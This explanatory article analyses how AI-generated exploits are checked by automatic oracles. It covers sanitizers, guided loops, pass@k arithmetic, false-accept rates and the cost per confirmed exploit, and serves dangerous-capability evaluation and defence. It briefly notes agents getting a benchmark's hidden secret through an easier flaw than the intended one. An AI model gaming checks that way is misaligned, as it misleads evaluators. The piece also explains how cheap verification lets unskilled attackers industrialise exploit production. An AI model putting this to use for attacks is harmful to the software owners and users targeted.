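# Automatic testing of AI-generated exploits and the value of repeated attempts in cyber offense

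## How a candidate exploit is tested by running it

Exploit generation means writing a program or an input that takes advantage of a software flaw. For decades it was slow, specialised human work. Large language models, the AI systems that write text and code, can now produce attempts in bulk. Many of these attempts fail, but they are still useful in bulk because a computer can run each one and check, often within seconds, whether it worked. With automatic testing, a model that often fails can still produce working exploits fairly reliably, at some price per success. Estimating how much an AI model could help an attacker therefore requires knowing how the testing works.

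A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. Official usage is broader. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen definitions, several of which cover weak procedures and internal controls as well as the faulty code that machine testing deals with.

Suppose an address-book program opens a file of contacts in which each entry gives the length of a name, followed by the name itself. The programmer set aside 16 bytes of memory (a buffer) for the name but didn't make the program check that the length is within that limit. This missing check is the vulnerability. If a file gives a length of 40, the program reads 40 bytes from the 16-byte buffer, so the last 24 come from whatever is next in memory.

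A proof of vulnerability (PoV) is an input that triggers the flaw, in this case a contacts file with one false number in it. It shows that the flaw is real, usually by causing a crash, and need not give anybody control of anything. An exploit uses the flaw to gain a capability, such as running code or reading protected data. If the 24 stray bytes held a password, and the program printed them on the screen, a file that reliably produced the printout would be an exploit. A candidate is one proposed PoV or exploit that nobody has tested yet, and an oracle is the automatic test that runs the candidate and returns a verdict: accept or reject. (Many papers write "proof of concept", or PoC, for both PoVs and exploits, which causes some confusion when people compare success rates.)

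How much a successful test proves depends on what the tester counts as success. DARPA, the US defence research agency, required a crash in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest between systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Its *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) counts a vulnerability only if it enables a "harness-reachable crash". A harness is a small program that feeds test inputs to a chosen part of the software. *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025), by Trail of Bits, a security firm that competed, describes the same task as finding an input that crashes the program or sets off a sanitizer. *ExploitGym* (May 2026), a benchmark by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, requires more than a crash. It gives an AI agent a proof of vulnerability for a real flaw and asks for unauthorised code execution.

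Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla rates a bug as severe based on its crash symptoms, generally without building an exploit, and that a single severe bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox.

### What the oracle looks at

The address-book program might read its 24 stray bytes and keep running, so an ordinary run would not reveal the error. Testers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, a set of added checks that stop the program and print a report when it performs a forbidden operation such as reading outside a buffer. The oracle for a PoV then only needs to run the program on the candidate file and check for the sanitizer's report, or for an exit code (the number a program returns when it ends) that signals a crash.

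A crash does not show that an exploit has gained a capability, so testing exploits requires a different oracle. For the address book, a tester could place a fresh random string in memory beside the buffer and accept any candidate that makes the program print it. The string is random and appears nowhere else, so it is practically impossible to guess. Wang and colleagues apply the same principle by giving each target a newly generated secret that only code running with forbidden privileges can read. The agent must submit the secret, but that is not sufficient to pass, because a second AI agent also reads the record of the attempt to judge whether it used the intended flaw or an easier one.

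The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted in Willison (2026), called exploit outcomes "straightforwardly testable success/failure trials". That is true when the tester controls the evidence, but less so when the candidate supplies part of it. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 20 known flaws in Java software. Each candidate was a small program that was supposed to print a marker after confirming that the attack had worked. The oracle checked for the marker and a clean exit. Where the researchers had supplied a suspected path through the code, it also checked that the run had reached the end of that path. Of 338 runs, 116 produced a candidate that passed. Comparison with the known locations of the flaws showed that only 65 of those candidates had reached the right place, so 44% of the accepted candidates were wrong. Even the remaining 65 had been shown only to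 reach the faulty code.

### The loop

Testing usually works as a loop. The model writes a candidate exploit, the machine runs it, and the oracle accepts or rejects it. If the run fails, the model uses its output to write the next candidate.

In the address book example, the model's first file might lack the header that the program requires, so the program exits immediately without crashing. The oracle rejects the file, and a record of which lines ran shows that the name-reading code never started. The model adds the header. The second file reaches the name-reading code but declares a length of 12, which fits. The third file declares a length of 40, the sanitizer halts the program, and the oracle accepts the file.

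*Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that receives a program's source code, the location of a suspected flaw, and a summary from static analysis, which examines code without running it. The agent writes a candidate input and submits it with a single command. A separate test environment then runs the input on a build of the program that contains the sanitizer suited to that type of flaw. If the program doesn't crash, the agent gets back the running time, the point where execution entered the program, and a code coverage report, which lists how much of each function ran. The cycle repeats until an input causes a crash or the budget runs out.

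In one logged case, the coverage report showed that only about 10% of a function had run. The model concluded that the program had stopped parsing the file early, and traced the problem to a misplaced terminator in its own input. In another case, the report showed that the inputs were running the code for the wrong one of two chips with similar names.

The team tried the system on 203 known flaws in ten open-source projects. With DeepSeek 3.2, a cheap open model, it produced crashing inputs for 130 of them. An agent built on GPT-5 did so for 56. That agent had a written description of each flaw and a trace of the original crash, but none of the system's analysis. The system also generated 32 inputs that crashed the repaired version of the software, so either the repair was incomplete or the input had hit some other flaw. Linking a crash to a particular flaw therefore takes a further comparison,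 because a crash oracle detects only that something broke.

### Filtering and guiding

Running candidate exploits serves two purposes, and distinguishing them makes the published results easier to understand. The first is filtering, in which the oracle tests each finished candidate and the tester discards the failures. The second is guiding, in which the model uses results from running the program to shape a candidate it is still building.

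AI bug reports had a bad reputation before systems began filtering out the false ones. According to Nebelwelt's *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a post from April 2026, people in 2025 mostly asked a chatbot to read a file and write up its flaws, and the results were usually unusable and flooded bug bounty programmes. In Mozilla's early experiments, models such as GPT-4 also read high-risk code without running anything, and they raised too many false alarms for the method to be practical at scale. Engineers spend a good deal of time dismissing false reports that take almost no effort to write. Mozilla's results improved with better models and a system that writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug, then drops the ones it cannot reproduce.

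Filtering needs only a yes or a no. Guiding needs more, since a bare rejection contains very little information about what to change. Desai and colleagues make this point about exit codes: they validate a candidate but do not steer the agent towards a better one. When the team switched off the feedback from running the program, the number of successes fell by about 25% with one DeepSeek model and 42% with the other. (The component bundles coverage with timing and entry points, so the drop does not isolate the value of coverage.)

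Other systems use failed attempts to guide later ones in different ways. *PoCGen* (2025), which targets JavaScript packages, passes error messages back to the model and marks which lines along the suspected path the failed candidate executed. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes a system that gives partial credit. An input that follows the whole path to the flaw without triggering it scores 0.8, so the search can distinguish it from one that the program rejected immediately. Anthropic, in an account of its work with Mozilla on Firefox, uses the term "task verifier" for a trusted check on whether an agent's output achieves its goal, and says the real-time feedback lets the agent keep refining its output until it succeeds.

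An older experiment puts rough numbers on the difference. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, took a set of small artificial programs on which language models had done badly. The original test showed the model a source file and demanded a bare answer, with no reasoning and no chance to run anything. Glazunov and Brand repeated it with up to twenty independent guesses per program, keeping the best. They then gave the models a debugger, a code browser, a Python interpreter and up to 16 steps per attempt. These are the average scores for GPT-4 Turbo, where 1.00 is perfect:

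| Type of program | One guess | Best of 20 guesses | One guided attempt | Best of 20 guided attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption (revised version) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the buffer overflows, a single guided attempt did far better than twenty filtered guesses. On the harder programs the two did equally well, and the best result needed both guidance and repetition. The comparison is confounded because a guided attempt uses more computing than a guess, and the models also gained room to reason, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. The model is also long out of date. Still, the table shows why "twenty attempts" means little without knowing what the model could do within each attempt.

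Current practice combines execution with a model's judgement. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model reads code, identifies a possible bug, runs the program to check whether the bug exists, and repeats these steps as needed before it files a report. A fresh copy of the model then receives the report and a request to confirm that the bug is "real and interesting". This last step filters for importance and relies on the model's judgement, while the earlier checks rely on execution.

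### When tokens become the limit

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) gave an influential answer to what still limits exploit production when a model can propose exploits and a machine can check them. Heelan published it in January 2026, after agents he had built on two commercial models wrote dozens of working exploits for a small JavaScript interpreter. He calls a task industrialised when the limit on output is the number of tokens an organisation can spend on it, and no longer the number of skilled people. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and suppliers charge by them.

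Heelan sets two conditions. First, an agent must be able to search the space of possible solutions without human help. This requires an environment to work in, suitable tools and a model good enough to react sensibly to what it finds. With a weaker model, extra tokens lead to repetition instead of further exploration. Second, the agent must have a way to verify its solution accurately, quickly and without human labour.

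An inaccurate verifier ends the search early by accepting an exploit that doesn't work, as happened with the Java flaws. A slow one limits how many candidates can be tested, however many tokens the attacker can afford. If people have to check the candidates, a backlog builds up. By the time researchers at Anthropic had validated and submitted their first Firefox bug, the model had produced fifty more crashing inputs.

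Heelan considers exploit development the ideal case. An exploit lets its user do something that should be impossible, so the verifier runs the exploit and then tries to do that thing. The interpreter in his experiments could not normally open a network connection, so in some tests the verifier waited for a connection, and if one arrived, the exploit had worked.

Heelan adds a question that applies to both conditions, whether the search can happen offline. Someone who has a copy of a program can crash it ten thousand times in private and use only the finished exploit on the real target. In other parts of an intrusion, some of the search has to happen on the live system, where one wrong action may alert the defenders and end the whole operation. Heelan lists several such parts, including gaining first entry, moving between machines inside a network, keeping access and carrying data out. First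 entry belongs on this list even though an attacker can prepare the exploit offline, because the attacker must still use it on somebody else's machine.

Heelan acknowledges that his experiments reveal little about live intrusions, and suggests an indirect indicator based on site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running. Like intruders, they can make a single mistake that can't be undone, such as deleting the main database. He argues that if companies can sell agents that use general-purpose models to do this job, the same models can probably handle more of an intrusion. The analogy seems sound for irreversible mistakes, but it omits the defenders who try to detect an intruder and throw them out.

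### Why evaluators care whether success is recognisable

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how far an AI model could help someone cause serious harm. *FUSE* (2026) defines what it measures as the model's ability to advance an adversary along a path to misuse, and separates this from realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent and the safeguards around the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies increasingly rely on outside evaluators for such tests before they deploy a model. A high score is at least a warning, and Wang and colleagues note that on their own benchmark it reflects stronger exploitation ability or risk, not necessarily a better model.

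*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main evaluation methods: automated tests, probing by experts, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who do not. Automated tests are easy to repeat and cover a lot of ground, but they poorly reflect the back-and-forth of real misuse. This is a serious gap when testing exploits, because much of their success comes from that back-and-forth.

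If a person who cannot write exploits uses a model whose candidates work one time in fifty, they need a way to find the one that works. Without a test, they can only try the fifty plausible files on the victim. With a copy of the target and an oracle, a computer can try all fifty overnight, and reading the results takes no expertise. The model is equally unreliable in both cases. Somebody has to build the oracle, but sanitizers are free, and a skilled person needs to write a given test only once.

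Carlini and colleagues report something close to this scenario. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening to find a flaw that would let them run code on a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote from the model's developer, and it does not include how many nights produced nothing. Someone who can test exploits automatically can discard the failures and ask again, so the failed nights would matter less.

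Repeated attempts help much less when results are slow or ambiguous. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, as it can when testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget.

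## The arithmetic of many attempts with an automatic test

Suppose a single candidate has a chance p of working against a particular target. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one works is what remains:

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

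AI papers call the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k, or coverage (unrelated to code coverage). If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, a hundred attempts include a success 63% of the time, and three hundred do so 95% of the time. As a rule of thumb, reaching 95% takes about 3/p attempts, so a model with a tenth of the success rate needs about ten times as many.

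In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, up to 250 attempts at each bug in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs with test suites that can check a repair. With one attempt per bug, the model fixed 15.9% of them. With 250, at least one attempt fixed the bug in 56% of cases. The best system at the time fixed 43% with a single attempt.

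Evaluators must estimate such figures from a limited number of runs. If one run in ten succeeds, putting p = 10% into the formula gives 41% for five attempts, but this method underestimates on average. The usual method is to calculate the share of all possible sets of five runs, drawn from the ten, that contain the successful one, which is exactly half. In general, with c successes in N runs, the estimate for k attempts is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If all ten runs fail, the estimate is zero for every k up to ten, although a target with p = 10% would produce ten failures about a third of the time.

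*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) counts any self-contained procedure, however large, as one attempt, as long as each run starts afresh with the same chance of success. By that definition, the whole guided loop on the address-book program is one attempt, which has a higher p and costs more than a bare guess. The candidates inside the loop are not independent, because the model builds each one on the last failure. Runs also stop being independent if lessons carry over from one to the next, which usually helps the attacker. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite its own instructions after each failed run at a set of beginners' hacking puzzles. This worked better than the same number of fresh runs, so the chance of success within k independent attempts can understate what a persistent attacker would achieve.

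### Why the curve flattens

The formula holds for one target at a time. Suppose that p is 10% for half of a hundred targets and 0 for the other half, which the model cannot break. The average p is 5%, and putting that into the formula predicts a 92% success rate after fifty attempts. The true rate is just under 50%, because the model will have broken nearly all of the first half by then, and further attempts will not break any of the second half.

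The same error appears in real data. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small Llama model solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Most collections of problems have a spread of difficulties instead of two groups, so the curve bends gradually. On a single target with p = 1%, every 69 further attempts halve the remaining chance of failure. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why averages over many problems improve more slowly. Failure on each problem falls exponentially, but a tail of very hard problems slows the fall in the average failure rate. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) show that if the density of problems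 with success rate p behaves like p^(α−1) near zero, the share still unsolved after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). With α = 0.5, each halving of the unsolved share requires four times the total number of attempts. Meir and colleagues report that α is usually below 1 for language models.

A very small p is hard to tell from zero. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) call cases with p = 0 blind spots, which more samples from the same model cannot remove. On 500 software repair tasks, eight attempts by GPT-5.4 nano included a correct repair for 79.0% of tasks, and sixteen attempts for 79.2%. This plateau suggests a ceiling, but Sunkaraneni and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove one. In tests by Brown and colleagues, one small model solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with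 ten thousand, while the Pythia family of models solved none of the same problems in ten thousand attempts.

Switching to a second model helps less than expected because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that adding a second model to the small Llama raised success by 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 points it would have added if the models' failures were independent. All 175 systems submitted to the public leaderboard had failed the same 26 of the 500 repair tasks.

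Repeated failure on a target is therefore evidence that it is one of the hard ones. In the half-and-half example, ten failures lower the chance that a target is breakable from 50% to 26%, and fifty failures lower it to about 0.5%. This affects how someone with many targets should divide their attempts. Meir and colleagues compare two ways of using a fixed budget. Working on each problem until it is solved can use up the whole budget on the first very hard one. Trying every problem once, dropping the solved ones and repeating avoids this, and they prove that no other schedule of independent attempts does better when nobody knows in advance which problems are hard.

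Knowledge about the targets improves the results. In Bae's hardest test, scheduling attempts based on a related model's past results on the same problems raised the share solved from 14% to 27%, mainly by dropping hopeless ones. Without those past results, no strategy Bae tried beat simple rotation.

This suggests that how much an attacker gains from repetition depends heavily on whether they need a particular system. An attacker who will accept any victim can move on after a few failures and compromise the easy targets, but one who needs a particular system is limited to that system's p.

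### Finding a working candidate and recognising it

So far the arithmetic has counted a target as solved if any candidate works, which is useful only to somebody who can tell which candidate that is. Brown and colleagues tested how much this matters on MATH, assuming the solver has no answer key. As the number of samples per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried picking the most common answer, picking the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and combining the two methods. The largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, and all three methods levelled off at around 100 samples. Voting fails when correct answers are rare, because an answer that appears once in a thousand samples won't be the most common.

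Selection without an outside test has improved since then. On the software repair tasks, Sunkaraneni and colleagues had language models criticise and compare the eight candidates without seeing the hidden tests. The system solved 76.4% of tasks, against 67.0% for a single attempt and 79.0% for always picking a correct candidate when there was one. They also prove that a weak judge can be enough if it makes many independent comparisons. If the judge prefers the better of two candidates with probability 1/2 + σ, a majority vote over r comparisons is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). With σ = 0.1, about 230 comparisons reduce this bound to 1%.

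The weak point of this result is its assumption of independence. Iyengar examined eight language-model judges and found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems fooled at least six of them. Asking for nine verdicts instead of one changed success on those problems by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, though it added as much as 4.8 points on a set of science questions. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models grade 128 of their own candidate answers per problem. Extra computing made the rankings steadier, but wrong answers still outranked right ones. By the study's estimate, this bias accounts for 91% to 99% of the ranking error as computing grows.

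Running a candidate exploit avoids most of this trouble because the evidence comes from the target program. A judge and a model may make the same mistake about a buffer's length, but that mistake doesn't affect the sanitizer's report.

### When the oracle makes mistakes

Oracles err in two directions. Call the share of working candidates that an oracle accepts its sensitivity, s. Its false accept rate, f, is the share of non-working candidates that it wrongly passes. Of all candidates, a fraction ps work and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)f don't work and pass anyway. The share of accepted candidates that work, known as precision, is therefore

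precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Among 10,000 candidates with p = 1%, 100 work and 9,900 do not. An oracle that never misses a working candidate (s = 1) passes all 100. If its false-positive rate is f = 1%, it also passes 99 bad candidates, so precision is about 50% even though the oracle judges 99% of candidates correctly. If f = 0.01%, it passes about one bad candidate and precision is about 99%. Generating 100,000 candidates instead produces ten times as many of both good and bad candidates, so precision does not change.

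Precision depends on how f compares with p. An f of 0.01% is excellent when one candidate in a hundred works, but it gives only 50% precision when one in ten thousand works. The hardest targets, where an attacker would most want to rely on many attempts, therefore also require the most accurate oracle.

False rejections do less harm than false acceptances because a model can generate another exploit to replace one that was wrongly rejected. Bae added errors to the oracle in simulations where models solved between 1% and 9% of problems per attempt. Wrongly rejecting 20% of correct answers barely changed the benefit of a well-informed schedule. Wrongly accepting 2% of incorrect answers removed about 40% of the benefit, and accepting 5% removed nearly all of it. A false acceptance takes the problem out of the queue, so it gets no further attempts.

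Iyengar gives an exact formula for this situation. Let A = ps + (1 − p)f, the chance that the oracle accepts a given candidate. Someone who makes up to k attempts and keeps one accepted candidate, chosen at random or simply the first, ends up with a working one with probability

precision × [1 − (1 − A)^k]

With p = 1%, s = 1 and f = 1%, a hundred attempts yield a working exploit 44% of the time, compared with 63% for a perfect oracle, and further attempts never raise the success rate above about 50%. Iyengar also shows that false accepts lower the success rate by at most k × f. With f = 0.01% and a hundred attempts, the loss is at most one percentage point, so a good oracle is almost as useful as a perfect one for modest numbers of attempts.

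Across a mixed set of targets, precision falls as attempts increase. In the earlier example, half of the hundred targets have p = 10% and half have p = 0. With an oracle whose f is 1%, about 84% of the accepted candidates work after one attempt on each target. If the attacker makes up to fifty attempts per target and stops at the first acceptance, about 66% work, because the breakable targets drop out while the impossible ones keep getting chances to produce a false accept.

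### The resampling limit, and whether it binds for exploits

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used this arithmetic to make a general argument against relying on repeated attempts. They took two sets of small programming tasks, accepted programs that passed the original unit tests, and checked those programs with a much larger set of tests. Accepted programs by weaker models failed the larger set more often than those by stronger models. If a strong model is right on its first try more often than a weak model is right after passing the original tests, the weak model can't catch up by resampling, however many attempts it makes.

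They also assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed the tests. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. At higher penalties, it was often best to make no attempts. They again attribute this to the mix of easy and hard problems. In their figures for one Llama model, the tests passed 25% of wrong programs, and the model was right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. These figures imply that about 96% of the programs that passed were correct on easy tasks, compared with 37% on hard ones.

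The argument holds for any f above zero, but it makes a practical difference only when f is not negligible compared with p. Stroebl and colleagues exempt oracles such as proof checkers, which don't accept false proofs. Many exploit tests seem closer to a proof checker than to a short list of unit tests. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the agent must submit a hidden string, which a program compares with the right answer (*Beyond Success Rate*, 2026). If the string contains 64 random bits, a blind guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion tries.

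Wei and colleagues, with Stroebl as joint first author, go further and write that cybersecurity tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers". If so, the gain from repeated attempts depends mainly on how varied they are. The team reports that less than $36 of computing raised an older open model's success rate on the hacking puzzles by more than 40% relative to a baseline of 58%.

"Inherently" is too strong. An agent can obtain a hidden string through an easier flaw, which is why Wang and colleagues add a second check. If the oracle in the Java experiment missed no candidate that reached the right place, its 51 wrong acceptances imply an f of about 19% per run, well inside the range where the limit binds. (Later sections on crash detectors and on flaws that do not crash the program take up the measured error rates.)

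Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass a fixed set of tests rises with the ability of the model that wrote them, from 1.5% for an early 7-billion-parameter model to 31% for GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict what Stroebl and colleagues found, because the two results measure different things. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are more convincing, so its accepted programs can be right more often even though each wrong one is more likely to pass. Whether exploit oracles behave the same way is an open question, but it would be unwise to measure f with one model and assume the same value for the next.

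So for exploits, the ceiling matters mostly when the oracle is bad. A planted secret like the one in the address-book example can push f so low that the ceiling has no noticeable effect. The harm from a false accept also varies widely. On a private copy of the target, it wastes some of a reviewer's time, but using a faulty exploit on a live system may alert the defenders.

### What a confirmed success costs

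*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the expected cost of a correct answer as the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 1% of the time, a correct answer costs $1,000 on average. If the chance of success is zero, the expected cost is infinite.

For exploits, the bill should include the automatic test and a person who checks what the oracle accepts. Every candidate incurs the cost of generation and testing. A fraction A of the candidates passes, and each of those incurs the cost of a review. A fraction ps of the candidates works and passes, which makes the cost

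cost per confirmed success = [generation + test + review × A] / (ps)

The formula treats the human reviewer as infallible, and it leaves out the cost of building the oracle in the first place.

The figures below are illustrative and based on p = 1%, $0.10 per test, $100 per human review, and either $10 or $1 to generate each candidate.

| Who or what filters the candidates | $10 per candidate | $1 per candidate |
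|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything, no automatic test | $11,000 | $10,100 |
| Oracle with s = 1, f = 5% | $1,605 | $705 |
| Oracle with s = 1, f = 1% | $1,209 | $309 |
| Oracle with s = 1, f = 0 | $1,110 | $210 |
| Strict oracle with s = 0.5, f = 0.01% | $2,122 | $322 |

When each candidate costs $10 to generate, even a mediocre oracle removes most of the cost, because a person no longer has to review a hundred candidates to find the good one. Perfecting the oracle saves comparatively little more, since the best-case total of $1,110 consists of $1,000 for generation, $10 for testing and $100 for the single review. Heelan would call such a task industrialised.

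Cheaper generation changes which errors are expensive. At $1 per candidate, the oracle with f = 5% costs more than three times as much per success as the perfect one, because people now spend most of the budget reviewing duds. The strict oracle rejects half of the working exploits, so it costs more per success than the oracle with f = 5% at $10 per candidate, but less at $1. Iyengar found a related effect in software repair. With only one attempt, filtering repairs through a language-model judge lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there were no others to replace them. Strict filtering helped only with about four or more attempts.

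Several attempts with a cheaper, weaker model can also fix more bugs for less money than one attempt with a stronger model. At 2024 prices, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, fixed 26.7% for $51. Each fixed bug cost about 12 cents with DeepSeek's model and 64 cents with Claude. Selecting the successful fixes added no cost because the benchmark already included tests.

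These prices assume that every target has the same p. An attacker who doesn't know which targets are hopeless also has to pay for attempts on those. In the earlier example of a hundred half-and-half targets, with $10 per candidate and a perfect oracle, an attacker who knew which fifty were breakable would pay about $201 per confirmed exploit. Without that knowledge, an attacker who allows up to fifty attempts on each target pays about $709 per confirmed exploit and breaks nearly all fifty. Giving up after ten attempts lowers the price to about $356 but yields only 33 exploits.

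## Crash detectors, sanitizers and fuzzing harnesses

The usual oracle for memory errors in C and C++ programs is AddressSanitizer, a sanitizer that comes with the main compilers. Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues developed it at Google and describe its design in *AddressSanitizer*.

The tool reserves an eighth of the program's address space for a map called shadow memory. Each byte of the map describes eight bytes of the program's own memory. A 0 means the program may use all eight bytes, a number k from 1 to 7 means it may use only the first k, and a negative number means it may use none. The specific negative value shows why, for example because the program has already freed the memory.

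Before each read or write, the added code looks up the map entry for the address. If the entry is 0, the access goes ahead. If it is k, a small access goes ahead only when

(address mod 8) + size of the access ≤ k

A 13-byte buffer, for example, has the map entries 0 and 5. A one-byte read of its last byte, at position 12 counting from zero, passes because 4 + 1 = 5, which does not exceed the second entry. A one-byte read at position 13 gives 5 + 1 = 6, which exceeds it, so the program halts.

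AddressSanitizer surrounds each object with strips of forbidden memory, called redzones. Without them, objects could sit side by side in memory, and an overflow from one valid object into the next would not show up on the map. In the address-book program, the 17th byte of the overlong name falls in a redzone, so AddressSanitizer stops the program there. The tool also marks released memory as forbidden and delays its reuse. This catches use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has released.

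When the program stops, it prints the type of error and the chain of function calls that led to it. For memory that the program requested while running, the report can also show where the program obtained and released it. The report proves that a forbidden access occurred, but it doesn't show what an attacker would have found at that address, because the redzones have changed the layout of memory.

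Serebryany and colleagues found that AddressSanitizer slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by 73% on average and raised memory use to 3.4 times normal. LLVM's current manual page, *AddressSanitizer*, gives a typical slowdown of 2x. At that rate, a test that took a tenth of a second would take about two tenths, which hardly matters when an AI agent spends minutes thinking about each target. The slowdown matters more in fuzzing, where the same computer runs a huge number of inputs.

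Among the other sanitizers, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches operations whose results the C language does not define, such as some integer overflows. MemorySanitizer catches decisions based on memory the program never initialized, LeakSanitizer catches memory the program never releases, and ThreadSanitizer catches two threads using the same memory without coordination.

Java checks array bounds itself, so the address-book error would raise an ordinary exception in Java. Jazzer, a fuzzing tool for Java, instead monitors functions that an attacker could misuse, such as those that start other programs or open files. It reports a finding when a test input reaches one of these functions in a form the program should have blocked. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the AI Cyber Challenge, lists one finalist that patched the Java sanitizers and another that loosened them. A looser check is a worse final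 test but might provide more hints during a search.

### Harnesses and partial credit

A tester can test the address-book program by giving it a file, but a software library only provides functions for other programs to call, so somebody has to write a harness that calls them. According to *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a harness has to turn raw bytes into arguments of the right type, call the library's functions in a sensible order, handle errors without crashing, and release all memory before it returns. A fuzzer then calls the harness repeatedly with different bytes.

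Fuzzers owe much of their effectiveness to tracking code coverage, which is the record of which code each input runs. Most random files fail the address book's header check, but if one happens to pass, it runs the name-reading code for the first time. The fuzzer keeps that file and makes its next changes to copies of it. Suppose the right header and a harmful length each take a million tries on average. Finding them one after the other takes about two million tries, while finding both by chance in the same file takes about a trillion.

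OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, runs this process continuously on more than a thousand open-source projects. It is still slow to find hard flaws. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a median of 324 days for fuzzing to reveal a vulnerability in those projects.

One weakness of coverage as a guide is that it changes little when an input runs the same code more often. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library, that appears only when a single frame contains 65,536 slices, while ordinary video uses a handful. An input with ten thousand slices is much closer to the flaw than one with ten, but it runs nearly the same lines, so coverage gives a fuzzer little basis for preferring it. Anthropic's model found the flaw after fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it for years.

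A harness can also prevent the fuzzer from reaching some code. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the compression library zlib, in which the harness compiled, ran and reached the main compression function but never set an optional file header. The code that handles the header therefore could not run, whatever bytes the fuzzer tried. To address this, FuzzAgent, a system of AI agents that writes and revises harnesses, shows the model which functions and branches have not run. When Lyu and colleagues switched off this analysis, total branch coverage across 20 libraries fell by 18.5%.

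### Checking which flaw caused the crash

Testers check whether an input hit a particular known flaw by running it on two versions of the program, one from before the repair and one from after. The address-book file with the false length should crash the old version and leave the new one running. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws from 188 projects, accepts an input only if it crashes the old version but not the new one. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), one mode of the AI Cyber Challenge did the reverse and required the flaw to appear only after a given code change.

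Inputs that crash both versions fail the test, but Wang, Shi and colleagues used such inputs to find 17 incomplete patches and 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked how often the comparison is wrong. They examined all 1,286 inputs that passed in one complete run by the model GLM-5.3. They judged that 89 had triggered a different flaw from the intended one, and for another 10 the evidence was too thin to tell. Counting only inputs confirmed to have triggered the intended flaw lowered the model's score from 85.3% to 78.8%. A language model made many of these judgements, so the exact figures need independent checking.

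One such error involved the font library HarfBuzz. The intended flaw was in the code for one kind of font table, but the model's input triggered a flaw in the code for another. The input passed because the "fixed" version also contained a separate repair for the second flaw. Even among tasks whose materials Ding and Wu found consistent, the input triggered the wrong flaw in 3.7% of passes.

The comparison can also reject a correct input. Ding and Wu found 178 tasks in which the repair had left another path to the same flaw open. An input that takes this path does what the task requires, but is rejected because it crashes both versions.

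Some benchmarks also check the sanitizer's report. *CyberBinGym* (2026) requires the expected type of failure in the flawed build and no failure in the patched one. This helps, but it does not always identify the flaw, because one flaw can crash a program in several places and two flaws can crash it in the same function.

A benchmark that credits a model for triggering the wrong flaw overstates how well the model can follow a description of a flaw, but an attacker may find a different flaw just as useful. If nobody has discovered the flaw before, there is no fixed version of the software to compare with, so the tester has only the crash as evidence.

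### Turning a failed run into a hint

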